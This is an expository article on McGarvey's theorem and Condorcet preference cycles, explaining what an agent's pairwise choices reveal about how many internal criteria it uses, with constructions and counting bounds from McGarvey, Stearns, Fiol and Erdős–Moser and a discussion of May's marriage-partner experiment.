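# McGarvey's theorem and what preference cycles reveal about the number of internal criteria

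## Criteria, majorities and cycles inside one agent

A preference cycle is a chain of pairwise preferences that returns to its start, such as *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*. A person or group with such preferences cannot rank the options from best to worst. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majority voting can produce a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking. The smallest example has three voters, who rank three candidates *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, best first. Two voters put *a* above *b*, two put *b* above *c*, and two put *c* above *a*.

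Condorcet's own example of a cycle had 60 voters. In the translation in Barnett's *The French Connection* (2020), 23 of them rank the candidates *abc*, 17 *bca*, 10 *cab*, 8 *cba* and 2 *bac*. Candidate *a* then beats *b* by 33 votes to 27, *b* beats *c* by 42 to 18, and *c* beats *a* by 35 to 25. Condorcet treated each comparison as a proposition that could be true or false, which Barnett traces to his interest in the probability that a vote gives the correct answer. He saw a cycle as a set of propositions that contradict one another, and as a sign of uncertainty in the voters' opinions.

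The same arithmetic applies to a single agent that judges by several criteria. Suppose a tenant compares three flats by rent, commute and size, and prefers whichever flat in a pair is better on more of these criteria.

| Criterion | Ranking | *a* or *b* | *b* or *c* | *c* or *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | *abc* | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| Journey | *bca* | *b* | *b* | *c* |
| Size | *cab* | *a* | *c* | *c* |
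| Majority | none | *a* | *b* | *c* |

Economists have reasoned in this way since the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Kenneth May explained the cyclic preferences of experimental subjects this way in 1954. *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* (Butler and Blavatskyy, 2019) applies the same reasoning to one person who chooses among risky options by their attributes. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected in the 1980s that a moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank given options in only one way. She was objecting to the use of Arrow's theorem, which concerns procedures that must turn every possible combination of rankings into a collective ranking. The tenant's cycle requires only one combination, so the objection does not apply to it.

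McGarvey proved in 1953 that majority voting among enough rankings can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences. If the voters are criteria inside one agent, his theorem raises the inverse question of whether an observer who sees only the agent's choices can tell how many criteria the agent has and how much each one counts.

### Terms

The agent chooses between n options using k criteria. Each criterion is an internal evaluator that ranks all the options from best to worst without ties. A profile lists the criteria with their rankings, and several criteria may share the same ranking. Unless weights are mentioned, all criteria count equally, and the agent prefers one option to another when more than half of the criteria do. (An agent that instead adds up scores for each option never cycles, because the totals form a ranking.) The margin of a preference is the number of criteria that favour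 the winner minus the number that favour the loser. All three of the tenant's preferences have margin 1.

A tournament is a set of pairwise preferences with exactly one winner for every pair of options, as in a round-robin competition without draws. It is transitive if it has no cycles, and a single ranking then reproduces every choice in it.

With n options there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. Each pair can go two ways, so there are 2 to the power n(n−1)/2 tournaments. Condorcet counted 8 for three candidates, 64 for four and 1,024 for five. The number of rankings grows more slowly, from 6 to 24 to 120. On three options, a single criterion can therefore account for six of the eight tournaments. The other two are the cycle and its reverse. On five options, it can account for fewer than one in eight.

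### Why a cycle takes at least three criteria

An agent with one criterion follows that criterion's ranking, so its preferences can't form a cycle. Every option in a cycle loses to another option in it, but the highest-ranked of those options can't lose to any of the others.

With two equal criteria, a majority requires both to agree. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, point out that the majority preferences of two voters are their unanimous preferences, which are transitive. If both criteria rank *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, both rank *x* above *z*. Where the criteria disagree, there is a tie. For example, the rankings *abc* and *bca* agree only that *b* is better than *c*, so *a* is tied with both. Two equal criteria yield a complete tournament only when their rankings are identical, and the tournament is then that ranking.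 Two criteria with unequal weights cannot produce a cycle either, because the heavier criterion decides every pair.

When two criteria disagree about a pair of options, an agent that has to choose must break the tie somehow. If it consults a third ranking, it chooses as three equal criteria would under majority rule. If it takes whichever option it noticed first, two criteria are enough for a cycle. With the rankings *abc* and *bca*, for example, the agent prefers *b* to *c*, and accident may lead it to prefer *a* to *b* and *c* to *a*. A cycle therefore implies at least three criteria if a strict majority of them supports each preference, but an observer who cannot rule out arbitrary tie-breaking cannot rely on this lower bound.

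Counting agreements gives the same bound and also shows that four equal criteria cannot produce a three-cycle (a cycle of three options). Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, use the fact that any ranking agrees with either one or two of the three preferences in a three-cycle. Three criteria can therefore supply at most six agreements. A majority of three is two, so the three preferences need six agreements in total, and the profile *abc*, *bca*, *cab* supplies exactly six. Four criteria can supply at most eight, but a strict majority of four is three, so the cycle would need nine.

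It also follows that the preferences in a three-cycle cannot all have majorities of more than two to one among the criteria behind it. Condorcet seems to have known this. He wrote that cycles would not arise if each proposition needed "a plurality of one third", which is correct for three candidates if he meant a margin of more than a third of the votes.

### Long cycles need no more criteria than short ones

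A cycle through ten options indicates no more criteria than a cycle through three, partly because every tournament with a cycle contains a three-cycle. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan cite this fact from John Moon's 1968 work.

To prove this, suppose a shortest cycle in the tournament has at least four options, and that in it *w* beats *x* and *x* beats *y*. The tournament also includes a result between *w* and *y*. If *y* beats *w*, then *w*, *x* and *y* form a three-cycle. If *w* beats *y*, removing *x* leaves a cycle with one option fewer. Both cases give a shorter cycle, which contradicts the assumption.

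The proof works only if every pair has a winner. Suppose four criteria have the rankings *abcd*, *bcda*, *cdab* and *dabc*. Each step of the cycle *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, *c* over *d*, *d* over *a* has a three-to-one majority, while *a* ties with *c* and *b* with *d*. This record has a four-cycle but no three-cycle. An observer who checks only triples may therefore miss a cycle if they have not seen the agent choose between every two options.

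Three criteria can produce a cycle of any length. Suppose the options are divided into three blocks, P, Q and R, and all three criteria rank the options within each block in the same order. The first criterion ranks the blocks PQR, the second QRP and the third RPQ. By majority, every option in P beats every option in Q, every option in Q beats every option in R, and every option in R beats every option in P. The agent's preferences therefore form a cycle through all the options, running down through P, Q and R and then from the last option of R back to the first of P.

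Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give an example of this kind, though they use it to criticise measuring inconsistency by counting cycles. A person compares 102 shapes numbered 0 to 101 and always prefers the larger number, except that 0 wins against 101. That one reversal creates a cycle through all 102 shapes and 100 three-cycles, since every shape from 1 to 100 forms one with 0 and 101. Three criteria are enough to produce all these preferences, with shape 101 alone in the first block, shapes 100 down to 1 in the next, and shape 0 in the last. So neither the length of the longest cycle nor the number of three-cycles measures the number of criteria.

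### The inverse problem

The question of what an agent's choices reveal about its criteria has three parts, which need different evidence.

Bachmeier and colleagues define the majority dimension of a tournament as the smallest number of equally weighted voters (here, criteria) whose majorities produce it. McGarvey's theorem guarantees that this number exists. It is 1 for a transitive tournament and 3 for the tenant's cycle, and it is always odd. Suppose an even number of criteria produces a tournament. Every margin is then even, and a tournament has no ties, so every margin is at least 2. Removing any one criterion leaves every margin at least 1, so the remaining criteria produce the same tournament and the even number was not the smallest.

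An agent may contain more criteria than its choices require. Adding two criteria with exactly opposite rankings to any profile leaves every pairwise margin unchanged, and therefore every winner. The tenant's cycle is thus compatible with three criteria or any larger odd number. It is also compatible with six, if each of the three rankings occurs twice, and adding opposed pairs to those six gives every larger even number. A three-cycle therefore rules out only one, two and four equal criteria. In general, pairwise majority choices can establish a minimum number of criteria but not a maximum, however many options the observer tests.

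Under weighted majority, an option wins a pair if the criteria favouring it have more than half of the total weight. If rent and journey each have 49 per cent of the weight and size has 2 per cent, the tenant makes the same choices as with equal weights, because any two criteria still outweigh the third. Given these three rankings, the cycle shows only that no single criterion has half the weight or more. Weights also make it hard to tell how many criteria there are, because one criterion of weight 2 has the same effect as two criteria of weight 1 with the same ranking.

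### Winners, margins and frequencies

How much an observer can infer about the number of criteria also depends on the kind of data. A record of winners shows only which option in each pair the agent prefers, while a record of margins also shows by how much. Bachmeier and colleagues define a majority dimension for records of margins too.

Condorcet's 60 voters illustrate the difference. An observer who learns only the winners can conclude that there are at least three voters. An observer who also learns the margins, which are 6, 24 and 10, can conclude more. Each voter's ranking agrees with either one or two of the cycle's three preferences, so it adds either −1 or 1 to the sum of the margins. That sum is 40, so there must be at least 40 voters. Forty are enough if 15 have the ranking *abc*, 17 have *bca* and 8 have *cab*. Condorcet's other 20 voters form ten pairs with opposite rankings,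 which cancel out. If the observer does not know that the weights are equal, three criteria with weights 15, 17 and 8 would fit the same margins.

Election margins are public, but an observer of a single agent usually sees only its choices. The observer may see the same choice many times and so learn how often the agent takes *a* when offered *a* or *b*. An agent that decides every pair by majority vote among three fixed criteria would choose *a* every time if two of them favored it, so a frequency of two thirds does not show that two criteria out of three favor *a*.

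Regenwetter and colleagues describe an academic adviser whose student proposes two meeting places at a time. In 30 choices between each pair, she picks *a* over *b* 20 times, *b* over *c* 20 times and *c* over *a* 20 times. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, which gives the ranking *abc* on Mondays, *bca* on Wednesdays and *cab* on Fridays. These are Condorcet's rankings, but she uses one each day instead of combining them by majority vote, so every choice she makes follows a ranking.

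If an agent follows a single ranking on each occasion, though not always the same one, its choice probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequality: the probability of choosing *a* over *b*, plus that of *b* over *c*, minus that of *a* over *c*, is at most 1. The adviser's figures just satisfy it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A second adviser in the same paper chooses *a* over *b* and *b* over *c* 90 per cent of the time each, and *a* over *c* 70 per cent of the time. His most frequent choices form a ranking, but his sum is 1.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce these probabilities. If he followed a ranking each time, he would rank *a* above *b* and *b* above *c* together at least 80 per cent of the time, and would therefore choose *a* over *c* at least that often.

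An observer who sees each choice only once cannot apply this test. If the student offers the first adviser *a* or *b* and then *b* or *c* on a Monday, and *c* or *a* on a Wednesday, the recorded choices form a three-cycle. Only two rankings produced this cycle, but a majority would need three.

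## McGarvey's theorem of 1953 and its first use for a single person

Condorcet's example proves that majority voting can produce a cycle, but it leaves open whether some tournaments are impossible however many voters take part. In *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, McGarvey (1953) proved that simple majority voting can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences, even when every voter has a consistent ranking without ties.

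For a single agent, this means that any tournament an observer might record could have come from majority voting among some list of equally weighted criteria. An observer who sees only which option wins each pair can therefore never refute the claim that the agent decides by majority among its criteria. The claim becomes testable only with a further assumption, such as that the agent has at most five criteria, or that the criteria rank the options in some known way.

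### The construction

McGarvey's method adds two criteria for each preference. Suppose the agent prefers *u* to *v*, and the other options, in any order, are *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₘ. The two criteria have these rankings, best first:

- *u*, *v*, *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₘ
- *x*ₘ, …, *x*₂, *x*₁, *u*, *v*

Both new criteria rank *u* above *v*, which adds 2 to the margin of that preference. Each remaining option is above *u* and *v* in one ranking and below them in the other, and the two criteria list the remaining options in opposite orders. They therefore disagree about every other pair, so no other margin changes.

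Repeating this for each of the n(n−1)/2 preferences gives every winner a margin of 2, which completes the proof. The list then contains n(n−1) criteria, which is 6 for three options, 12 for four and 90 for ten. The majorities are as narrow as an even number of criteria allows. With ten options, 46 of the 90 criteria favor the winner of each pair.

The tenant prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. The method gives the rankings *abc* and *cab* for the first preference, *bca* and *abc* for the second, and *cab* and *bca* for the third. These are Condorcet's three rankings, each occurring twice.

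The method also works for a record with ties, since a tied pair simply gets no criteria of its own. With a small change, it can also produce margins of any size. Including the two criteria for *u* over *v* five times gives that preference a margin of 10, so the method can produce any set of even margins. For a set of odd margins, one can start with a single criterion that has an arbitrary ranking. It contributes 1 or −1 to each margin, which leaves an even amount to add. A mixture of odd and even margins is impossible, because every margin has the same parity as the number of criteria. Apart from this restriction, a record of margins cannot refute the claim that the agent uses majority rule, and neither can a record of winners.

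This freedom depends on the criteria being rankings. Suppose that each criterion instead accepts or rejects three statements about a flat: that it is cheap, that it is near work, and that it is both. Any criterion that accepts "both" must also accept "cheap", so a majority for "both" is also a majority for "cheap". No number of criteria can therefore accept "both" and reject "cheap" by majority. Nehring and Pivato (2010), in *Incoherent majorities*, extended McGarvey's theorem to sets of logically connected statements like these. They showed that majority voting can yield any combination of judgements for a variety of such sets, though not for this one.

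### An example with four options

Suppose an agent prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 1, and also 1 to 3 and 4 to 2. The first four preferences form a cycle through all the options. McGarvey's method produces this tournament with 12 criteria:

| Preference | Rankings added |
|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 1234 and 4312 |
| 2 over 3 | 2314 and 4123 |
| 3 over 4 | 3412 and 2134 |
| 4 over 1 | 4123 and 3241 |
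| 1 over 3 | 1324 and 4213 |
| 4 over 2 | 4213 and 3142 |

Each preference has seven criteria for it and five against. However, three criteria with the rankings 2341, 1342 and 4123 produce exactly the same choices:

| Pair | 2341 | 1342 | 4123 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 or 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 or 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 or 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 or 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
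| 4 or 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Three is the smallest number that works, because a cycle requires at least three equally weighted criteria. The majority dimension of this tournament is therefore 3, a quarter of the number McGarvey's method uses. McGarvey aimed to prove that a suitable list exists, so the length of his list is not an estimate of how many criteria an agent has.

The two lists have only one ranking in common, 4123. An observer who knows all six choices therefore cannot tell how many criteria there are or how they rank the options. For example, the observer cannot tell whether any criterion ranks option 2 first and option 1 last, because one of the three does and none of the twelve do.

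### Why pairwise choices set no upper limit

A ranking and its reverse cancel out, because each of any two options gains one supporter. Adding 500 such pairs of rankings to the three criteria in the example gives an agent with 1,003 criteria. Each preference that had two criteria for it and one against now has 502 for it and 501 against. The winners and margins are the same as before, so a record of either sets no upper limit on the number of criteria.

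The proportion of criteria behind each winner does change, from two thirds to barely more than half. Proportions alone set no upper limit on the number of criteria either, because counting every criterion twice leaves them unchanged. But an observer who knows both a margin and the proportions can work out the total. In Condorcet's 60-voter example, *a* beat *b* by 6 votes, or 55 per cent to 45. Those 6 votes are 10 per cent of the total, which must therefore be 60. An observer can get both figures from election returns, but neither from one person's choice between two options.

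Transitive choices fit any number of criteria, since all the criteria may have the same ranking. The criteria may also differ. With the rankings *abc*, *acb* and *bac*, majority voting favors *a* over *b* and *b* over *c* by two to one, and *a* over *c* unanimously. An agent whose only criterion has the ranking *abc* would make the same choices.

With three criteria and three options, each criterion can have any of six rankings, which makes 216 combinations. A cycle occurs only when the criteria have Condorcet's three rankings or the reverses of those rankings. Each set can be distributed among the criteria in six ways, so only 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle. If every combination were equally likely, an agent with three criteria would choose as if it had a single ranking about 94 per cent of the time. Consistent choices between three options are therefore weak evidence that an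 agent has only one criterion.

### Odd and even numbers of criteria

McGarvey's list contains an even number of criteria, but the majority dimension of a tournament is always odd, so the list has at least one more criterion than necessary.

In the four-option example, the list of 12 criteria contains 4312 and its reverse, 2134, which cancel out. Removing both leaves ten criteria and the same margins, and removing any one of those ten leaves nine criteria and the same winners.

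If an observer can show that three criteria could not have produced a tournament, four could not have produced it either, because removing one of the four would leave three that still produce it. Likewise, ruling out five criteria also rules out six.

McGarvey's construction also limits how many criteria an observer can prove an agent has. It produces any tournament on n options from n(n−1) criteria, one of which is always superfluous. A record of winners among four options therefore cannot prove that an agent has more than 11 criteria, even if it has a thousand. Constructions published from 1959 onwards lower this limit considerably. To prove that an agent has many criteria, an observer must see choices between many options.

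Ties reverse the rule about odd numbers, because an odd number of criteria cannot divide equally. Only an even number can produce a record with a tie, so the majority dimension of such a record is always even, as Bachmeier and colleagues note. The four-cycle with two ties in the previous section has majority dimension 4, because four criteria can produce it and two cannot.

Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan point out in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) that reversing every voter's ranking reverses every majority without changing any level of support. A tournament and its reverse therefore have the same majority dimension. If an observer asked the tenant which of two flats to reject instead of which to take, and the tenant used the same criteria, the answers would give the same minimum number of criteria.

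### May's experiment with marriage partners

The issue of *Econometrica* after McGarvey's article contained a paper on cycles in individuals' preferences, *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954). May argued that in many economic situations utility theory cannot represent people's preferences even approximately. Utility theory assigns a number to each option and assumes that a person prefers the option with the higher number. In its cardinal form the numbers also measure how much better one option is than another, while in its ordinal form only their order matters. Both forms require transitive preferences, because the order of numbers contains no cycles.

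May combined this requirement with experimental evidence of circular preferences and a theory of how they arise. He argued that we should expect such preferences when a person judges by many criteria.

His best-known experiment used hypothetical marriage partners. According to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, May asked 62 college students to compare three partners in pairs. The descriptions gave each partner's intelligence, looks and wealth:

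| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| *y* | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| *z* | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

The partners rank *xyz* in intelligence, *yzx* in looks and *zxy* in wealth. These are Condorcet's three rankings with different letters. A student who prefers whichever partner is better on more attributes will choose *x* over *y* for intelligence and wealth, *y* over *z* for intelligence and looks, and *z* over *x* for looks and wealth.

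May took the circular preferences he observed as evidence against utility theory. If a student's cycle reflects a settled preference, no assignment of numbers to the three partners can reproduce it. May's broader claim about "many economic situations" needs more support, since the partners were hypothetical and their descriptions put the three attributes in conflict. Fishburn shared May's doubts about transitivity, arguing that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings. He thought most decision theorists had no good reason for their aversion to such preferences.

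### Whether the students used three criteria

The written descriptions May gave the students allow a stronger test than photographs alone would have, because they specify three attributes and the partners' ranking on each. With only photographs, a cycle would have been consistent with three criteria but given little reason to believe there were exactly three.

Suppose a student decides by majority among these attributes, possibly with unequal weights. If one attribute has more than half of the weight, the student follows its ranking, which is *xyz*, *yzx* or *zxy*. If every attribute has less than half, any two outweigh the third, and the student chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. Apart from exact ties, only these four of the eight possible tournaments can occur. The rankings *xzy*, *yxz* and *zyx*, or a cycle in the opposite direction, would count against this explanation.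 The explanation is therefore testable, unlike the claim that the student has some criteria or other.

It loses this advantage if students also judged by attributes that the descriptions left out. One student may have assumed that a rich partner would be arrogant, and another that a plain one would be kind. McGarvey's method can produce any of the eight tournaments if the number of criteria is unlimited.

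A student who used only two of the three attributes is less likely to have produced the expected cycle. Fishburn describes the additive difference model, in which a person compares two options attribute by attribute, gives each difference a score that grows with its size, and adds up the scores. Unlike majority rule, this model takes account of how much better one partner is on each attribute. Suppose a student applied it to intelligence and wealth alone. To prefer *y* to *z*, the student would have to give the step from fairly intelligent to intelligent more weight than the gap between poor and rich. To prefer *z* to *x*, the student would have to give the step from well off to rich more weight than the gap between fairly and very intelligent. The student cannot hold both preferences if a wider gap on an attribute always counts for at least as much as a narrower gap within it. The small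 step in intelligence would outweigh the large gap in wealth, and therefore also the small step in wealth, which would outweigh the large gap in intelligence. The small step in intelligence would then count for more than the larger gap that includes it, which contradicts the assumption.

The same contradiction arises for intelligence and looks, and for looks and wealth. Under this family of rules, the cycle *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, *z* over *x* is therefore evidence that the student used all three attributes, if the student used no others. It does not show that the student counted them equally or used majority rule, because adding up scores for differences can produce the same cycle.

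Both arguments assume that the choices express a stable preference. May's descriptions give each partner one best, one middle and one worst attribute, which makes hesitation likely. A student who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle one time in four and the expected cycle one time in eight, while a student who counted the three attributes equally would produce the expected cycle every time. The expected cycle is therefore eight times as likely under equal counting as under coin-tossing. This favours counting, but it is not conclusive for a student who made each choice only once.

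Repeated choices provide better evidence on this point, and they give less support to cycles. *Transitive Mate Preferences* reports an experiment in which participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners, for both short-term and long-term relationships. The researchers compared four models in which preferences are transitive with four that allow cycles, and all the transitive models fit the choices better. This is a reason to doubt that stable cycles are common when people choose partners, but not a reason to think that people use a single criterion, because transitive choices are compatible with any number of criteria.

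## How many criteria a pattern can require: the bounds of 1959 to 1992

McGarvey's construction uses 90 criteria for ten options, far more than any tournament of that size needs. Three later constructions reduced the number that always suffices, which also lowered the largest number of criteria an observer could prove from n options. A counting argument from the same period shows that some tournaments need many criteria, whatever rankings one chooses.

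Both limits concern the largest majority dimension of any tournament on n options. *Puzzle #28*, a worked exercise on a website about voting methods, proves that this number never falls as n grows. Removing an option from every ranking does not change the majorities between the others, so a set of options needs at least as many criteria as any of its subsets.

### Stearns: about one criterion for each option

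McGarvey's method uses two criteria for each preference. Richard Stearns showed in 1959 that roughly one criterion for each option is enough. In *A note on the voting problem* (1992), Fiol gives Stearns's bound for n options as n+2 when n is even and n+1 when n is odd, with ties allowed. Without ties, the bound falls by one, to n+1 for even n and n for odd n.

Fewer criteria are needed because the same criteria can settle many pairs of options at once. Suppose an agent prefers *a* to *b*, *c* to *d* and *e* to *f*. The rankings *abcdef* and *efcdab* agree on these three preferences and disagree about every other pair of options. Two criteria can therefore settle any number of preferences, as long as no option appears in more than one of them.

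A round-robin schedule divides all the pairs into rounds of this kind. Ten players need nine rounds, so two criteria per round give 18, compared with McGarvey's 90.

*Puzzle #28* then halves this number, in what its text describes as a simpler version of Stearns's result. The second ranking in each round serves only to cancel unwanted preferences, and a well-chosen schedule makes the rounds cancel each other's. Place an odd number of options in a circle. Each criterion puts a different option first, then that option's two neighbours, then the two options two places away, and so on. Within each couple, the criterion follows the agent's preference. For five options the schedule is:

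| Criterion | First | Second and third | Fourth and fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 and 5 | 3 and 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 and 3 | 4 and 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 and 4 | 1 and 5 |
| D | 4 | 3 and 5 | 1 and 2 |
| E | 5 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |

Options 1 and 2 form a couple only in criterion D, which ranks them as the agent does. A and E put 1 above 2, while B and C put 2 above 1. These four cancel out, so D decides the pair by three to two. The same happens for every pair because the circle is symmetrical. A reflection that swaps the two options in a pair also swaps, among the other four criteria, those that favour one option with those that favour the other.

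This gives n criteria for odd n, and every preference has a margin of 1. For even n, adding a dummy option and deleting it from the finished rankings gives n+1 criteria.

### Fiol: starting from options without a cycle

Fiol's construction saves a few more criteria by starting with a group of options that contains no cycle. One criterion is enough for such a group, however large.

Stearns had shown that every tournament on n options contains a cycle-free group of at least log₂ n + 1 options, with the logarithm rounded down. Such a group can be built by choosing the option with the most wins, which beats at least half of the others, then choosing the option with the most wins among those it beats, and so on. Each option chosen beats all the later ones, so the group has no cycles. With ten options, the first choice beats at least five others, the second beats at least two of those five, and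 one of these two beats the other, which makes a group of four.

Fiol then adds the remaining options two at a time and shows that each addition needs at most two more criteria. Suppose *n* criteria, with *n* odd, already produce the right results among the old options, and the pattern requires new option *a* to be preferred to new option *b*. Of the old criteria, (*n* + 1)/2 rank *b* first and *a* last, and the rest rank *a* first and *b* last. As a result, *b* beats every other option and *a* loses to every other option, each by a margin of 1.

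Some of these results are wrong, and two new criteria correct them. The old options fall into four groups:

| Group | Correct result against *a* | Correct result against *b* |
|---|---|---|
| P | Wins | Wins |
| Q | Loses | Wins |
| R | Loses | Loses |
| S | Wins | Loses |

One new criterion ranks the options P, *a*, Q, *b*, R, S. The other ranks them S, *a*, R, Q, P, *b* and reverses the order inside each group. Both put *a* above *b* and everything in Q and R, and both put everything in P and Q above *b*. These are exactly the results that needed correcting, and two extra votes outweigh a margin of 1. The new criteria disagree about every other pair, so no other result changes.

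For ten options, one criterion covers the four that form no cycle. Adding the other six takes three steps and six more criteria, so seven criteria are always enough. In general, if L is log₂ n rounded down, the bound is n−L when n−L is odd and n−L+1 otherwise. Bachmeier and colleagues quote it in the simpler form n−L+1. The proof requires a tournament without ties because it relies on an odd number of criteria at each step.

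### Erdős and Moser: large blocks of preferences

The bounds of Stearns and Fiol grow almost in proportion to n, the number of options. Erdős and Moser (1964), in *On the Representation of Directed Graphs as Unions of Orderings*, proved that a constant times n/log n criteria are enough, even for records with ties. The number of criteria required per option therefore approaches zero as n grows.

The simplest case of their method is a star, in which one option beats a set of others. Two rankings can produce a star and leave all other pairs tied. If *a* beats *b*, *c* and *d*, the rankings *abcd* and *adcb* both put *a* first and list the other three in opposite orders. Further options *e* and *f* go below these four in one ranking and above them in the other, which gives *abcdef* and *feadcb*. Every preference in a tournament belongs to the star of the preferred option, so combining the stars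 of all n options produces any tournament from at most 2n criteria.

Erdős and Moser's first lemma replaces the single winner with a set. If every option in a set A beats every option in a set B, two rankings can produce all of these wins while leaving every pair within A or within B tied. One ranking lists A and then B, and the other does the same with the order inside each set reversed.

Their second lemma combines several such blocks that share no options. One ranking lists the blocks in some order and the other lists them in reverse, so options from different blocks are tied. A round of a round-robin competition is the case where A and B each have one member. Such a round settles at most n/2 preferences with two criteria, while blocks with larger sets can settle a number proportional to n log n.

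Any large tournament must contain large blocks. Among 1,024 options, each option beats about half of the others on average, so it beats all five members of a randomly chosen group about one time in 32. On average, then, about 32 options beat every member of a group of five (unequal numbers of wins only raise this average), and for at least one group the number is 32 or more. That group and 32 of the options that beat it form a block of 160 preferences among only 37 options. One can set those 37 aside, look for another block among the rest, and combine all the blocks in the same two rankings.

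Among n options, about √n beat the same ½ log₂ n others, which makes a block of about ½√n log₂ n preferences. Repeating the search a number of times proportional to √n yields the n log n preferences. A tournament has about n²/2 preferences, and dividing this by n log n gives the order n/log n.

The division is too simple as it stands, because large blocks become harder to find as fewer preferences remain unsettled. Erdős and Moser always settle the largest available combination of blocks next. They show that these combinations remain large enough until fewer than about n²/(log n)¹³ preferences are left. For the rest they use a weaker lemma, which says that any e preferences include a combination of at least √e/8 of them. This final stage adds little to the total because so few preferences are left.

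The proof is general, but the constant in its bound is enormous. *Puzzle #28* puts the bound at just under 140,000 n/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is smaller than n only if ln n exceeds 140,000, so n must have more than 60,000 digits. For any number of options an agent could compare, Fiol's construction gives a smaller bound. Erdős and Moser's theorem matters because it gives the right rate of growth, as the lower bound shows.

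### Counting profiles

Stearns obtained the lower bound by comparing the number of tournaments with the number of profiles. Each of k criteria can rank n alternatives in n! ways, and the order of the criteria does not matter, so there are about (n!)^k/k! profiles. There are 2^(n(n−1)/2) tournaments. Each profile produces at most one tournament, so k criteria cannot produce every tournament if there are fewer profiles than tournaments.

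With 19 options and three criteria, the numbers are:

- 19 options form 171 pairs, so there are 2¹⁷¹, or about 2.99 × 10⁵¹, tournaments.
- 19! is about 1.22 × 10¹⁷. Its cube, divided by 3! = 6, gives about 3.0 × 10⁵⁰ profiles.

Even if every profile produced a different tournament, three criteria could produce only about a tenth of the tournaments on 19 options. The rest need at least five, since the majority dimension of a tournament is odd. With 18 options, there are about 4.4 × 10⁴⁶ profiles of three criteria and only 1.1 × 10⁴⁶ tournaments, so counting doesn't rule out that three criteria could produce them all.

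The same comparison gives the rate of growth. Specifying a tournament takes n(n−1)/2 binary digits, and specifying a ranking takes log₂(n!). The rankings of k criteria must together contain enough information to determine the tournament, so k must be at least n(n−1)/2 divided by log₂(n!). Since n! is less than nⁿ, log₂(n!) is less than n log₂ n. Some tournament on n options therefore needs more than (n−1)/(2 log₂ n) criteria.

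Stearns's own bound is 0.55 n/ln n. Its constant is higher than the one for tournaments, which is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, because he counted records with ties, in which each pair has three possible outcomes instead of two. Replacing 2 with 3 in the calculation gives (ln 3)/2, or about 0.549. As Bachmeier and colleagues point out, Stearns's bound does not rule out that a fixed number of criteria could produce every tournament, since the records that need many criteria might all contain ties. They rule this out by counting only tournaments.

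The count and Erdős and Moser's construction together show that the largest majority dimension grows like n/log n, up to a constant factor. The constant remained very uncertain. Erdős and Moser could not raise its lower bound above (ln 3)/2, and they thought their methods could not show that the ratio of the largest dimension to n/log n has a limit.

The following table compares the bounds for tournaments, with the superfluous criterion removed from McGarvey's and Stearns's totals. The last column comes from the count.

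| Options | McGarvey: enough | Stearns: enough | Fiol: enough | Some tournament needs at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| 19 | 341 | 19 | 15 | 5 |
| 100 | 9,899 | 101 | 95 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 998,999 | 1,001 | 991 | 59 |

### What an observer can conclude

A record of winners can sometimes reveal much about the number of criteria, despite what McGarvey's theorem might suggest. The count shows that some tournament on 100 options would prove that an agent has at least 11 criteria, provided that the agent decides by majority and counts its criteria equally. By Fiol's bound, no tournament on ten options can prove that such an agent has more than seven.

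For any fixed k, almost all large tournaments need more than k criteria. This is because the number of binary digits needed to specify a tournament on n options grows roughly with n², while the number that k rankings can supply grows only with k times n log n. The share of tournaments that three criteria can produce falls abruptly as options are added, from at most one in ten on 19 options to at most one in 650 on 20 and fewer than one in 10¹⁵ on 25.

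These proportions describe tournaments drawn at random, so they do not show that most agents have many criteria. An agent with three criteria always produces one of the rare tournaments that three criteria can produce. This rarity can even support the claim that an agent has few criteria. If three rankings reproduce all 300 pairwise choices among 25 options, coin-tossing is a very poor explanation, because it would produce such a record less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

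Haphazard choices, by contrast, can make an observer overestimate the number of criteria. An agent that tossed a coin for each of the 300 pairs would almost certainly produce a tournament that three criteria cannot produce by majority rule. An observer who assumed majority rule would have to conclude that the agent had at least five criteria, although it had used none. A large majority dimension is therefore evidence of many criteria only if the observer has reason to think that the choices are stable.

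The count also does not identify any tournament that needs many criteria. It shows only that there are too few profiles with a small number of criteria to produce every tournament. For a particular tournament on 19 options, an observer knows only that most tournaments of that size need at least five criteria. Trying every three-criteria profile to determine whether this one does would take about 10³⁴ years at a billion profiles a second.

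Showing that a particular tournament needs many criteria requires finding a property that tournaments built from few criteria cannot have. Alon, Brightwell and colleagues (2006) proved in *Dominating sets in k-majority tournaments* that the number of criteria limits how large a group of options must be for every option outside it to lose to at least one member. A tournament that requires a group larger than the limit for a given number of criteria therefore needs more criteria. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan have since found an explicit tournament with only 23 options that needs more than five.

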